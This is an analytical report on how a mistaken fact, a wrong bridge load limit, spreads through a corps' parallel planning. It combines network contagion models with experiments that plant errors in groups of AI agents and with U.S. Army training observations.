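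β applies to one round and *q* to the whole planning period, so the two can differ a good deal. Suppose a division receives three warning orders and an operation order that all contain the error, and each gives it a fresh chance to go wrong. A β of 0.44 is then enough to produce a *q* of about 0.9, if the division never recovers. The chances are unlikely to be so independent in practice, since a staff that doubted the claim the first time will probably doubt it again.

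While few agents have adopted the claim, the equation becomes simpler. Hardly anyone reads two wrong messages at once, so the chance of picking up the claim is roughly β times the sum of the senders' adoption probabilities. The claim then grows in each round by a factor of about

1 − δ + βρ,

where ρ is the "spectral radius" of the network that connects the agents. This factor is greater than 1 when βρ > δ. In words, a new error tends to multiply when transmission times the spectral radius exceeds recovery.

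Epidemiologists use the same condition for diseases, and *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) credits it to a 2003 paper on epidemics in networks. The condition is an approximation, and *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) shows that the real threshold can be higher. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) adds that an error above the threshold may still die out by chance in a finite network. Chance would matter a lot in a network of only 13 headquarters.

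### What the spectral radius measures

The spectral radius describes how quickly the number of routes through a network multiplies as the routes get longer. To estimate it, one can count all the routes a message could take in one step, then in two, then in three, and so on. In the long run, each extra step multiplies the count by some average factor, and that factor is the spectral radius. Routes may visit the same headquarters more than once. (Mathematicians write the network as a table of ones and zeros, called an adjacency matrix, and define the spectral radius as the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues.)

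When orders flow only down the tree, the network has 12 routes of one link, from corps to a division or from a division to a brigade, and nine routes of two links, from corps to each brigade. It has no routes of three or more links, because the brigades send nothing on in this example, so its spectral radius is zero. *A Continuous Multi-Component Measure of Directed Acyclicity (DAG-ness)* (Csikos, 2026) gives a short proof that the spectral radius is zero for any network without loops.

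If every link runs both ways, a message at any division can take six two-step routes. It can go up to corps and down to any of the three divisions, including the one it came from, or down to any of the division's three brigades and back up. Each route ends at a division, where the same six choices are available again. Every two steps therefore multiply the number of routes by 6, an average factor of √6, or about 2.45, per step.

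Readers who know some linear algebra can check this by giving the corps a weight of 3, each division a weight of √6 and each brigade a weight of 1. The weights of each headquarters' direct neighbors then add up to √6 times its own weight. Because all the weights are positive, √6 is the largest eigenvalue.

If even one division can send messages back to corps, the spectral radius rises from 0 to 1. If all three divisions can but the brigades can't, it is √3, or about 1.73. The second case would roughly describe a corps that plans together with its divisions while the brigades wait for orders.

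### One-way flow

A one-way tree has a spectral radius ρ of zero, so βρ can't exceed δ, whatever the value of β. The model therefore predicts that an error won't keep multiplying, because eventually there are no new headquarters left for it to reach. The error can still reach most of the plans on its way down, as the average of 10.99 shows.

Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in a one-way chain of five agents, which also has a spectral radius of zero. After five rounds, the codeword had reached 92 percent of the agents on average, so a spectral radius of zero is not a sign of safety. Xie and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic and "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor". The next section covers measured spread in more detail.

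The mismatch is common in hierarchies. The spectral radius describes long-run behavior, but a message in a three-level tree doesn't travel long enough for that behavior to appear. Asllani, Lambiotte and Carletti (2018), in *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks*, examined networks from food webs to email systems and found that a small disturbance can grow strongly for a while even where the eigenvalues predict that it will fade. The effect is strongest in networks where influence flows mainly from one rank to the next. For an army, this temporary growth may be all that matters, because the operation begins before the disturbance has time to fade.

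The threshold also does not account for new errors. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) found that a one-way chain of agents built up about 1.7 times as much error as arrangements in which several agents did each step and combined their answers, even though the chain's spectral radius suggested it was the most stable. Parks and Alharthi attribute this to small mistakes that each agent added and that were never averaged out. They tested only three arrangements with one small model, so the result is best taken as a warning about relying on the spectral radius.

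### Two-way flow

When every link runs both ways, an error multiplies at first if β is greater than δ/√6. If a headquarters has a 50 percent chance of dropping the error in each round (δ = 0.5), a β just over 0.2 is enough. Since δ can't be more than 1, an error always multiplies at first if β is above about 0.41, however quickly headquarters drop it.

The reason is that a corrected error can come back. Suppose the corps engineers inspect the highway bridge and correct their records from Class 100 to Class 40. The 1st Division's plan still lists the bridge as Class 100. A corps planner who uses that plan to update the list of crossing sites may put the old figure back. The planner may even treat the plan as a second source for the figure, although the division got it from corps.

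In the single-pass calculation, each link gets one chance to pass the error on in either direction, again with *q* = 0.9 and no recovery.

| Where the error starts | Average plans affected, one-way | Average plans affected, two-way |
|---|---|---|
| Corps | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| One division | 3.70 | 10.59 |
| One brigade | 1.00 | 9.72 |

Two-way flow does not change how many plans a corps error reaches on its first pass, because the corps is already at the top. But a brigade's error now reaches almost ten plans instead of one. If each headquarters still starts an error with probability 0.05, the expected number of affected plans rises from about 1.6 to 6.5, mostly because of brigade errors.

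That is almost certainly too pessimistic. It assumes that a corps adopts a brigade's mistakes as readily as a brigade adopts the corps'. This is hard to believe for tasks or boundaries, but more plausible for reports about the enemy or the ground, which higher headquarters often get from below. If errors pass upward with probability 0.2 instead of 0.9, a brigade's error reaches only 1.9 plans on average and a division's reaches 5.2.

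Corrections can travel over the same links as errors. If a brigade's engineers measure the bridge and find it too weak for tanks, the correction stays in that brigade's plan when links run only one way, and the other 12 plans don't change. If links run both ways and each passes on the correction with probability 0.9, it reaches 9.72 plans on average, the same as for an error that starts in a brigade. This is a large benefit because brigades are often the first to see the ground.

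In the adoption model, δ is a fixed chance that each agent drops the claim, and an agent that has dropped it does nothing to help the others. Niu and colleagues include a separate state for agents that have rejected the claim and still have the evidence against it, but those agents don't pass the evidence on either. Both models therefore include the main drawback of two-way flow but leave out its main benefit, so on their own they can't show whether headquarters should communicate more.

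The √6 assumes that each extra link adds exposure without weakening the existing ones. Niu and colleagues also prove that if every sender instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its recipients, the threshold no longer depends on the number of links. A written order fits the first assumption, since each division gets the full text no matter how many others do. Telephone calls and visits by liaison officers fit the second better, because a chief of staff who spends an hour with one brigade has an hour less for the others.

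Errors also take time to spread, and planners have few rounds. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) handles a limited number of feedback rounds by treating each turn an agent takes as a separate point in the network. Since no message can travel back in time, this network is one-way and its spectral radius is zero, even if the original links ran both ways. The important measure is then how far the error spreads before the last round. With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the two-way tree has a growth factor of about 1.23 per round. Over four rounds, a small error would become roughly 2.3 times as common, which is a problem but a much smaller one than the word "threshold" suggests.

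### Assumptions that change the results

The calculations use the same *q* for every error and every link. In practice, a division copies a boundary almost exactly but rewrites the commander's intent, so *q* should be higher for errors in boundaries. Suppose *q* is 1 for half of corps errors and 0.8 for the other half. The mean is still 0.9, and the average number of affected plans rises only from 10.99 to 11.08. But the chance that a corps error reaches all nine brigades rises from 28 to 53 percent. Using a single average *q* for all kinds of errors would therefore understate the risk of joint failure.

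Independence matters even more. The 28 percent assumes that each staff has its own separate chance of stopping the error. If every headquarters used the same AI model, they might tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, there is a 90 percent chance that all 12 links pass the error on and a 10 percent chance that none does. The average is then 11.8 plans, not much higher than before, but the chance that all nine brigades are wrong more than triples to 90 percent. Errors that don't come from corps can also share a cause. If nine brigades take a bridge limit from the same faulty database, they can all go wrong without a corps error, and the figure of 2 in a trillion doesn't apply to them.

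The 5 percent chance of starting an error is also assumed to be the same at every level, but a corps has more staff and usually more time, so it may well make fewer mistakes per plan. If its error rate were half that of the other levels, its expected contribution would fall from 0.55 to 0.27 affected plans. The chance of a corps error reaching all nine brigades would fall from 1.4 to 0.7 percent, which is still billions of times the chance of all nine brigades making errors independently.

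There is little evidence for any particular value of δ. Xie and colleagues estimated it at 0.025 or less in all four arrangements they tested with codewords, which would mean that agents almost never recover. But the agents had no reason to reject a codeword, because it has no meaning, whereas a staff can check a load limit against a photograph of the bridge.

Finally, every error counts equally toward the total. A misspelled village name adds as much as a wrong bridge weight limit if each appears in nine brigade plans, although soldiers can work around the misspelling in a minute and the wrong limit could stop an entire corps at the river. The total also doesn't reflect when an error is discovered. A wrong refueling point is a nuisance if the brigade learns of it a day before the attack, but possibly a disaster if the tanks are already on the road.

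## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

The last section used round numbers for inheritance rates, but researchers have measured how errors spread in small groups of AI agents. They usually plant a known error in one place and follow it through the agents' messages. They plant errors because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out, many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a working system. Planting an error also allows a fair comparison, because researchers can run the same task with and without it.

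In the experiments below, agents answered questions, wrote code or shopped on a simulated website. None of the experiments used military orders, but their results are still relevant to a corps because both kinds of group are affected by what each member reads and who wrote it.

### One wrong agent or one wrong source

Yu and colleagues compared an error that reaches every agent with one that reaches only one. Their agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a test in which each question needs facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A language model changed only one name, relation, date or quantity in the text. In the "common exposure" runs, every agent that read the shared text got the altered version, while in the "localized exposure" runs, only one agent did. Another language model then graded the group's final answer, and the researchers compared the grades with those from runs on the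 original text.

The researchers arranged the agents in six ways: a sequence, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a few rounds of feedback, and a mesh in which all the agents exchange messages. They tested each arrangement on three models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, the largest of which has 122 billion parameters.

Averaged over the six arrangements, common exposure lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Localized exposure lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate when the text was correct, but its groups still lost 21 to 33 points under common exposure. The loss also depended on the arrangement. Accuracy fell from 38 percent to 8 percent in a mesh of 14-billion-parameter agents, but only from 34 percent to 28 percent when the same model worked with rounds of feedback.

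Votes and debates can correct an error when agents with the right information outnumber or persuade the agent with the wrong information. If all the agents have read the same wrong text, there are no correctly informed agents to outvote or persuade the rest.

In a corps, common exposure is like a wrong bridge limit in a database that every headquarters uses, or a wrong attack hour in an order that every division receives. Localized exposure is like one division misreading an order that the other two read correctly. The number of agents that made the mistake doesn't reliably show which case applies. Only the corps agent made a mistake when it dropped "assumed" from the engineers' note, but the divisions all read that agent's list and never saw the note. This was therefore common exposure from division downward, and the reassuring figure of 2 to 4 points doesn't apply.

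The scoring also differs from a corps's situation because each group in the experiment produced one answer, so one agent's mistake did no harm if the others outweighed it. In a corps, three divisions produce three plans, and all three have to work. If the 1st Division sends tanks over a weak bridge, it doesn't help much that the 2nd Division would have recognized the bridge was too weak.

### Predicting a group's response from its members

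Yu and colleagues also built a model that uses measurements of individual agents to predict how strongly the whole group will respond to an error. It has four steps:

1. Run each question with and without the planted error. A language model scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources, and irrelevance.
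2. For each agent, estimate how changes in the source text and in earlier agents' messages combine into a change in its input.
3. Estimate how much of that change carries over to the agent's output. A change of one kind can go along with a change of another, for example if an agent invents content to explain a wrong date.
4. Start from the measured change at the source and work through the agents in order, using each agent's predicted output to predict the next agent's input.

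In symbols, let *f* be the list of changes that reach an agent from the source and from earlier agents. Steps 2 and 3 estimate two tables of numbers, *A* and *M*, such that

change in input ≈ *A* × *f*, and change in output ≈ *M* × change in input.

Multiplying the *A*s and *M*s along each route from the source to the last agent, then adding the products for all routes, gives the predicted change in the final answer.

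An invented example with one kind of error shows why common exposure does so much more damage. Suppose a corps, a division and a brigade plan in that order, and a file on the highway bridge changes from right to wrong, counted as a change of size 1. When something a headquarters reads changes, its input changes by half as much, and its plan changes by 80 percent of the change in its input.

| Plan | Change if only the corps reads the file | Change if all three read the file |
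|---|---|---|
| Corps | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Division | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Brigade | 0.06 | 0.62 |

Each headquarters handles errors the same way in both columns, but the brigade's plan changes almost ten times as much when every headquarters reads the file. The brigade then gets the error both from the file and from the division's order, which has already picked up the error twice.

The model was good at ranking the real experiments by how strongly the group responded. Its rank correlation with the measured responses was 0.83 to 0.85 on the three Qwen models, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A regression that predicted the final answer directly from the source, ignoring the agents in between, had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.58. The model was much worse at predicting the size of the response. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the simple regression's 0.25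 or 0.26. In another test on ten topics, it ranked the photosynthesis results well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its predictions were off by 0.39 on average.

An army could therefore use such a model to find which arrangement of headquarters is most sensitive to an error, but not to forecast how many plans will be wrong. The estimates for each agent took about 100 measurements to become reasonably stable. A staff could collect that many in simulations, but hardly from real operations. The high correlations also call for some caution, because the language model that scored the changes received a description of the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence.

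### Errors that start at the center or at the edge

Xie and colleagues tested six widely used software frameworks for building teams of agents, using teams of three or four. They gave one agent, in its standing instructions, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then measured the share of agents whose output repeated or relied on the notice, excluding agents that mentioned it only to reject it.

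Two of the frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, have a central coordinator. In CrewAI, a manager gives directions to the workers, collects their results and gives new directions. In LangGraph, a supervisor picks one worker at a time. The error reached 100 percent of the agents in both frameworks when it started with the coordinator, but 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph when it started with a worker.

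Xie and colleagues conclude that the LangGraph supervisor stops the workers' errors from spreading, but that may be only part of the explanation. One agent in a team of four is 25 percent of the team, so averages of 10 and 16 percent suggest that the error often did not appear even in the output of the worker that had it. The supervisor may never have called on that worker, or the worker's task may not have involved the data source.

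The coordinator resembles the corps, and a worker resembles one of its divisions. The results fit the last section's guess that errors pass upward less readily than downward. But these teams have only two levels. A division reports to the corps but is also at the center of its own group of brigades, so an error there could reach all of its brigades even if the corps never picked it up.

The experiment planted the error in an agent's instructions, which agents generally treat as more binding than a line in a report. A division is similarly bound by a task or boundary in the corps order, but not by the corps' estimate of the enemy, so the 100 percent figure is probably too high for errors in that estimate.

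In a wider test, Xie and colleagues planted the notice in the agent that first received work, in teams built with all six frameworks. Five teams ended every run with all their agents affected. In the sixth, a one-way chain built with LangChain, an average of 89.2 percent of agents were affected. Some of the affected teams included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent. These agents read their teammates' work but probably had little to tell them that the notice was out of date, a weakness that a military crosswalk shares.

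How fast the error spread depended on how the agents were arranged. It reached most of the team by the second message in LangGraph, and within three messages in teams where every agent read the whole conversation. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time, which would leave more time to catch it, but an army that uses parallel planning deliberately gives up some of that time.

The codeword experiment from the last section gives a rough idea of how precise such figures are. The codeword reached 100 percent of the agents in a star and 98 percent when every agent could read every other. It reached 92 percent in the one-way chain but 82 percent after the researchers added some backward links, although more links should give an error more ways to spread. The researchers ran 20 trials for each arrangement, so a gap of ten points could well be chance.

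### When a chain reduces errors

A chain of agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked the mistakes that agents made on their own. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored how unsupported each claim was, partly by comparing it with reference facts and partly by asking a language model.

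In the three-agent chains, the score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.41 to 0.35. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains.

Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims between one agent's answer and the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share of tracked claims |
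|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed wrong | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| It was true, and the next agent spoiled or removed it | 3.8% |
| It changed meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

This is about as close as the experiments come to measuring an inheritance rate. About 29 percent of the claims stayed wrong or got worse, and counting partly improved claims as inherited raises the figure to 48 percent. Both figures are far below the 90 percent in most of the last section's examples.

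The scores may have fallen partly because the later models were more careful. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 almost certainly always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. A separate test compared all six possible orders. GPT-5.3's answers scored 0.42 when it went first, and 0.33 and 0.34 in the two orders where it went last, so it left fewer unsupported claims when it had two earlier answers to work from. This suggests that the chain itself accounts for a bit more than half of the improvement. GPT-5.3's factual accuracy was about 0.79 in either position, so the small loss of facts may have come from Llama rather than from the chain.

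Errors shrank in these chains but spread to nearly every agent in those of Xie and colleagues because the later agents in *Hallucination Cascade* could notice mistakes by going back to the original question and by using what their training had covered about photosynthesis, which was a good deal. An agent that reads a notice about a data source has no other information about where that source is.

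A brigade's agent could correct some errors from general knowledge but not others. If the corps order gave the weight of a main battle tank as 16 tons, the agent might well correct it, because tank weights are in thousands of public documents. The class of a particular highway bridge probably isn't, so the agent couldn't correct a mistaken "Class 100" this way and might find it plausible. Much of the useful information in an order is local and recent, so the dampening in these chains probably helps least with the errors that armies should worry about most.

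The claims that agents deleted or spoiled also matter more in an order than in an essay. Leaving out a doubtful sentence about the Roman Empire makes an answer safer, but leaving out a doubtful report of mines on the approach road could send troops down it without warning.

### What an agent can check against

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 kinds of fault in three agent systems and counted how many of the tasks each system normally solved it could still solve. The first system, MetaGPT, writes code in a fixed sequence of roles. The second, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables and has a judge agent that sends bad answers back for another attempt. In the third, Camel, two agents work together to shop on a simulated website. The researchers tested each system with GPT-5 and separately with the weaker DeepSeek-V3.

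A language model rewrote an agent's output by swapping in false facts, inventing steps of reasoning, or removing qualifiers such as "likely". Removing qualifiers closely resembles the loss of the word "assumed". MetaGPT still solved 45 percent of its usual tasks with GPT-5 and 23 percent with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 did better because it compared the messages it received with the original task, which stayed available in a pool of messages all the agents could read. A brigade can make a similar comparison if it has the corps commander's own words as well as the division's version.

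Another fault was a plan that nobody could carry out, for example because two steps each had to wait for the other. With such a plan, MetaGPT solved 44 to 56 percent of its usual tasks, while Table-Critic solved more than 89 percent. Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's better result to its judge and loop of corrections, though some of the gap may come from the two systems' different tasks.

The loop helped much less when the fault was in the user's request. With contradictory or vague requests, Table-Critic solved 17 to 41 percent of its usual tasks and MetaGPT 14 percent at most. The judge could compare an answer with the request, but the request itself was wrong. Some agents recognized that a request was vague but had to guess because they had no way to ask the user. A division staff that receives a strange task from corps has an advantage because it can send a request for information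 or telephone. An agent that drafts the division's order would need permission and a channel to do the same.

Jia and colleagues also tested "blind trust" by telling Table-Critic's judge to accept another agent's work without checking it, then planting errors in that work. The system solved 6 percent of its usual tasks with GPT-5 and 71 percent with DeepSeek-V3, because the weaker model often ignored the instruction and checked the work anyway. MetaGPT and Camel solved none of their usual tasks under blind trust.

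Human staff officers who have learned to treat a higher commander's assumptions as facts may still object when an assumption looks absurd. An agent instructed to do the same might follow the rule more strictly, especially if it is good at following instructions, so it matters how an army words those instructions.

### Whether hierarchies resist errors better

Hierarchies seem to have done better in two studies. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made some agents faulty in six systems and tested the systems on four kinds of task. They either rewrote an agent's role so that it would make mistakes or put mistakes directly into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in hierarchies, where one agent sits above two others that talk to each other. It fell by 10.5 percent in flat groups and by 23.7 percent in chains.

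Huang and colleagues explain that several agents do the same part of the task, so the higher-level agent can compare their answers and a wrong one stands out. A corps rarely has this advantage, since it gives its divisions different jobs. If the 1st Division plans to seize a bridge and the 2nd plans to block enemy armor, comparing their plans reveals contradictions between them but doesn't give the corps two independent answers about the bridge. A commander who has three staff teams analyze the same mission separately would be a better match for the agents' setup.

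*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with groups that worked independently, talked as equals, had a central coordinator, or mixed these methods. It tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks and gave every arrangement the same budget for reasoning. According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in the independent groups and 4.4 in those with central coordination. Using a statistical model, the scaling study found no clear link between error amplification and performance. The estimated effect was 0.014, with an interval from −0.047 to 0.074, so it could easily be zero.

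*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also gives a simple mathematical account of why a coordinator helps. Suppose *n* agents each do one part of a task, each makes an error with probability *p*, and any uncaught error spoils the result. If nobody checks their work, the chance of failure is at most *np*. A coordinator that catches a share *d* of the errors lowers this limit to *np*(1 − *d*). On this account, a drop from 17.2 to 4.4 would mean the coordinator catches about 74 percent of the errors.

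If three divisions each have a 5 percent chance of making an error, the chance of at least one error is about 14 percent. If the corps catches 74 percent of these errors, the chance that at least one gets through drops to about 4 percent. The corps' own errors are unaffected, because the calculation covers only the work that the corps checks. If the corps also has a 5 percent chance of making an error, it is now a more likely source of error than the three divisions together.

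The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. A central agent that reads everyone's work can catch errors from below, which is the benefit Huang and colleagues describe, but it can also spread its own errors to everyone. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, an error from a worker affected 9.7 percent of the agents in the LangGraph team, while an error from the supervisor affected all of them. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, every arrangement, including the hierarchy, did worse under common exposure than under localized exposure.

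The results support having a corps headquarters read its subordinates' plans closely. They give much less support for trusting the corps's own order, because nobody below the corps has both the authority and the information to correct it. The headquarters above an Army corps could help, but it is unlikely to know details such as the load class of a particular bridge.

### Whether stronger models inherit fewer errors

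Most of these experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen agents answered little more than a third of the questions correctly before anyone planted an error. GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 are much more capable, but newer models have overtaken them too. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes of its own, but the evidence is mixed on whether it adopts fewer mistakes from other agents.

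GPT-5 handled false facts better than DeepSeek-V3 in MetaGPT, where it could consult the original task. It did far worse when it was instructed not to check. The largest Qwen model was the most accurate on correct text, but its accuracy still fell by more than 20 points when all its agents read the same wrong text. This is unsurprising, since a good reader given a false document will usually give the answer it supports.

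*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that groups of agents can perform worse with larger models. It reports that groups of large models reached almost total agreement and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. The paper suggests that stronger models write more coherent and persuasive explanations, so other agents are more likely to defer to them. Agents at division could likewise accept a wrong bridge limit if a corps agent attaches a well-written justification to it.

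*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reported more encouraging results. Groups of language-model agents withstood faulty members better than groups of traditional software agents did, across several network shapes. But this comparison doesn't show whether stronger language models withstand faulty members better than weaker ones.

A fairly simple experiment is still missing. Researchers could give the strongest current models an order containing a plausible local error, have them write the subordinate plans, and count how many plans rely on the error. They could then repeat the test with a clean copy of the engineers' original note available to every agent. If the newest models looked for the note and used it without prompting, the high rates at which errors spread in older experiments would be a poor guide to how these models behave.

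### From test questions to military plans

A program or another model can check the answers to test questions and coding tasks. An operation order may be workable, risky or clumsy rather than simply right or wrong, and two good staffs can write different ones. This makes inherited errors in orders harder for researchers to measure, and perhaps harder for agents to notice. But the fixed format of orders makes some errors easier to find. For example, a program can compare two boundaries on a map much more reliably than an agent can judge an essay.

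Experiments with planted errors show what happens once an error exists, but not how often agents make one, so they provide no evidence for the 5 percent rate in the last section's calculations. Researchers also choose errors that are easy to trace through later messages, such as an outdated notice or a changed date. A slight shift in the commander's intent could do more damage and be much harder to count.

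The experimental agents also passed messages directly to one another, with no staff officer in between. In a headquarters, an agent's draft first goes through the staff and the commander, who might catch the wrong bridge limit if they know the area. If they miss it, their approval could make the error harder to challenge, because the division then receives it as the corps commander's order rather than a language model's output. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

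## How early warning orders spread an error before it is corrected

Parallel planning saves divisions and brigades many hours, but only because they build on work that the corps staff has not finished testing. In *Balancing Integration and Synchronization in Planning*, Army majors Campbell and Fujinaka (2025) draw on a large exercise to argue for releasing plans early. They write that a plan 70 percent complete now may still work when a complete one would come too late, and that staffs should leave subordinates time to refine it.

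A division can easily see some of the missing 30 percent, such as a supply plan that hasn't been added to the warning order yet, but it can't tell that a bridge's load limit is a guess.

### What the staff has checked when each order goes out

The sequence of planning steps determines which checks a staff can make before it releases each order. The table shows the best case, in which the staff carries out every step.

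| Order | Checks already made | Checks still to come |
|---|---|---|
| First warning order | A first reading of the mission from above | Mission analysis and everything after it |
| Second warning order | Mission analysis, commander's approval of the mission statement | War game, comparison of options |
| Third warning order | War game, comparison of options, commander's choice | Reconciliation of the annexes, crosswalk with other headquarters |
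| Operation order | Reconciliation, crosswalk, commander's signature | Confirmation brief, rehearsal |

An error about the ground, such as the wrong bridge limit, will usually enter during mission analysis, when the staff is also supposed to separate facts from assumptions. If the error reaches the second warning order, the check best suited to catching it has already failed.

The later checks mostly test things other than the bridge's load limit. A war game can show that units would arrive late or in the wrong order, but the staff running it normally assume the limit is correct. It can still help if someone asks what happens when the enemy destroys the bridge, because a plan that works without the bridge will probably work with a weak one.

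Tired staffs ask fewer of these questions. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, describes battalion war games held late at night, in which participants soon answer "no change" every time. Pitts, a retired Army colonel who observed many such staffs in training, recommends asking them whether they are sure and then naming something specific. An agent could keep asking all night, but it would need a reason to name the bridge in particular.

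### Divisions that skip the war game

The U.S. Army's Mission Command Training Program runs Warfighter exercises, in which corps and division staffs fight a simulated war for ten days while experienced officers observe and coach them. In the Army's January 2026 paper on division planning, these observers report that in most exercises the divisions did not analyze their courses of action. Planners developed a concept, and the staff went straight to targeting, which is deciding what artillery and aircraft will strike.

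The paper traces this partly to how divisions organize their planners. A plans cell works on the fight after next. A future operations cell then takes over the plan, refines it and prepares the next fight. The plans cell has nine authorized posts, while the future operations cell has only five. In the typical daily schedule, the future operations cell also had no working group. Some divisions tried to develop and analyze a course of action in a single meeting. The observers say this doesn't work because the analysis has to start from a finished course of action.

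The future operations cell is also supposed to revisit the plans cell's assumptions and use new reports to turn them into "facts or non-facts". If a division gives the cell no time to meet, it may therefore lose both the war game and a natural point to ask whether anyone has inspected the bridge. The observers found that the handover between the cells, which could let new people check the plan, typically meant dropping digital files into a folder. They recommend a briefing over a map, which they think can be done in 15 minutes.

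The paper gives no counts, and it mainly describes divisions already fighting. Divisions tend to gather the whole staff for one large planning effort before the fighting starts, so they may analyze their options more often then. Still, a brigade that receives a third warning order shouldn't assume that anyone has tested the plan in a war game.

For a division that is already fighting, the training program recommends giving the first warning order verbally and merging the second and third into one. In the 72-hour case, a corps that did the same would send nothing in writing until about hour 20. If a wrong bridge limit first appeared in the merged order and was corrected at hour 24, it would affect only four hours of the divisions' work. But the divisions would also lose about 12 hours in which they could have planned using the corps' mission analysis. That delay would be reasonable if the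 corps tested the plan in a war game. If it skipped the war game too, the divisions would get the order later and the plan would still be untested.

Requests for outside support add pressure to commit early. The program recommends issuing the merged order early enough for targeting staff to request aircraft and other support 72 to 96 hours ahead. A corps with only 72 hours' notice would have to request support for the opening attack almost immediately, before it had a plan.

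Those requests can then stop matching the plan they are meant to support. Another paper in the training program's series, published in July (Small Wars Journal, 2026), reports that divisions plan ground maneuver in one process and long-range artillery and air support in another, and that they vary in how well they match the two. If the corps moves the river crossing by six hours because of the bridge, the aircraft may still arrive at the old time.

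### Plans out of step and orders nobody received

Parallel planning also depends on the headquarters working on the same problem at the same time. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) found that the planning time frames of different echelons usually did not align. Subordinate units struggled to work out which planning effort their higher headquarters considered most important and who was in charge of it. The report lists wasted planning effort among the results.

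A correction may reach only part of a headquarters staff. In the same exercises, senior commanders often gave their subordinate commanders new guidance in closed sessions. Afterward, the chief of staff or operations officer might pass it to the planners but not to the rest of the staff, who kept working from the old guidance. Commanders also tended to treat these conversations as approval of a subordinate's plan, so there was no formal briefing where someone might have noticed a problem. If the corps commander told the 1st Division's commander about the weak bridge in such a session, the division's supply officers could still be sending fuel for tanks to the far bank the next morning.

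Orders can also fail to arrive. The U.S. Army's *FY 23 Mission Command Training in Large-Scale Combat Operation, Key Observations* (2024) describes divisions that published orders as sets of links to files on a network portal. The portals often lacked the bandwidth for these large files, and most systems showed a clear delay between a division publishing an order and its brigades receiving it. Divisions still assumed that "message sent" meant "message received". The report suggests that subordinates acknowledge receipt.

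A product can be out of date even when it arrives on time. Another Small Wars Journal article quotes an observation from the training program that many working groups and planning events took place at times that left their results out of date.

All of these failures make an error last longer. The corps may consider the bridge figure corrected as soon as it sends the new one, but the error persists at a brigade until somebody there opens the file and changes the plan.

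### Twenty hours with the wrong bridge limit

Suppose the corps sends an extra warning order at hour 4 to give the divisions a head start on their routes. The order includes the agent's list of crossing sites, which rates the highway bridge Class 100. At hour 22, a corps engineer finishing an annex rereads the original note, sees that nobody has inspected the bridge, and asks for an estimate from new drone photographs. The estimate is Class 40, too weak for tanks. The corps spends two hours changing its own plan and sends the correction with its operation order at hour 24.

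By then, the divisions have worked with the wrong figure for 20 hours. They have finished mission analysis, sent their own second warning orders, and started comparing courses of action. The brigades have also finished mission analysis and sent warning orders to their battalions.

| Headquarters | Products to redo |
|---|---|
| Corps | Crossing-site list, concept for the river crossing, traffic plan, orders to the bridging company |
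| 1st Division | List of facts, second warning order, courses of action for clearing the far bank, engineer tasks |
| 1st Division's lead brigade | Warning order to the tank battalion, crossing timetable, reconnaissance tasks |
| 3rd Division | Route plan, march timetable, refueling plan |
| 3rd Division's three brigades | March order, arrival times, first tasks beyond the river |
| 2nd Division | Length of the blocking task, with the ammunition and fuel for it |

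Eight headquarters have to change something. The 2nd Division never planned to use the bridge, but a slower crossing means it has to block the enemy armor for longer. Its brigades will probably need new timetables as well.

The error wastes less planning time than it appears to in the table. If the divisions had waited for a finished corps order, they would have started planning only at hour 24. With parallel planning, the 1st Division gets the correction at hour 24, has 16 hours until its own order is due, and can keep most of its work on the enemy and the roads, so it is very likely still further along than if it had waited.

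Most of the lasting damage is in what units have already done, rather than in the documents. The bridging company may have left at hour 10 for a site six hours away and begun unloading. Even if it got the correction at once, it would have to reload and drive back, and would reach the highway bridge after hour 30. The lead brigade's scouts have spent the night studying how to capture the bridge intact, and nobody has looked for a stretch of bank that could take a floating bridge. Early warning orders exist largely to start slow activities like these, so an error does more harm in them than in other orders.

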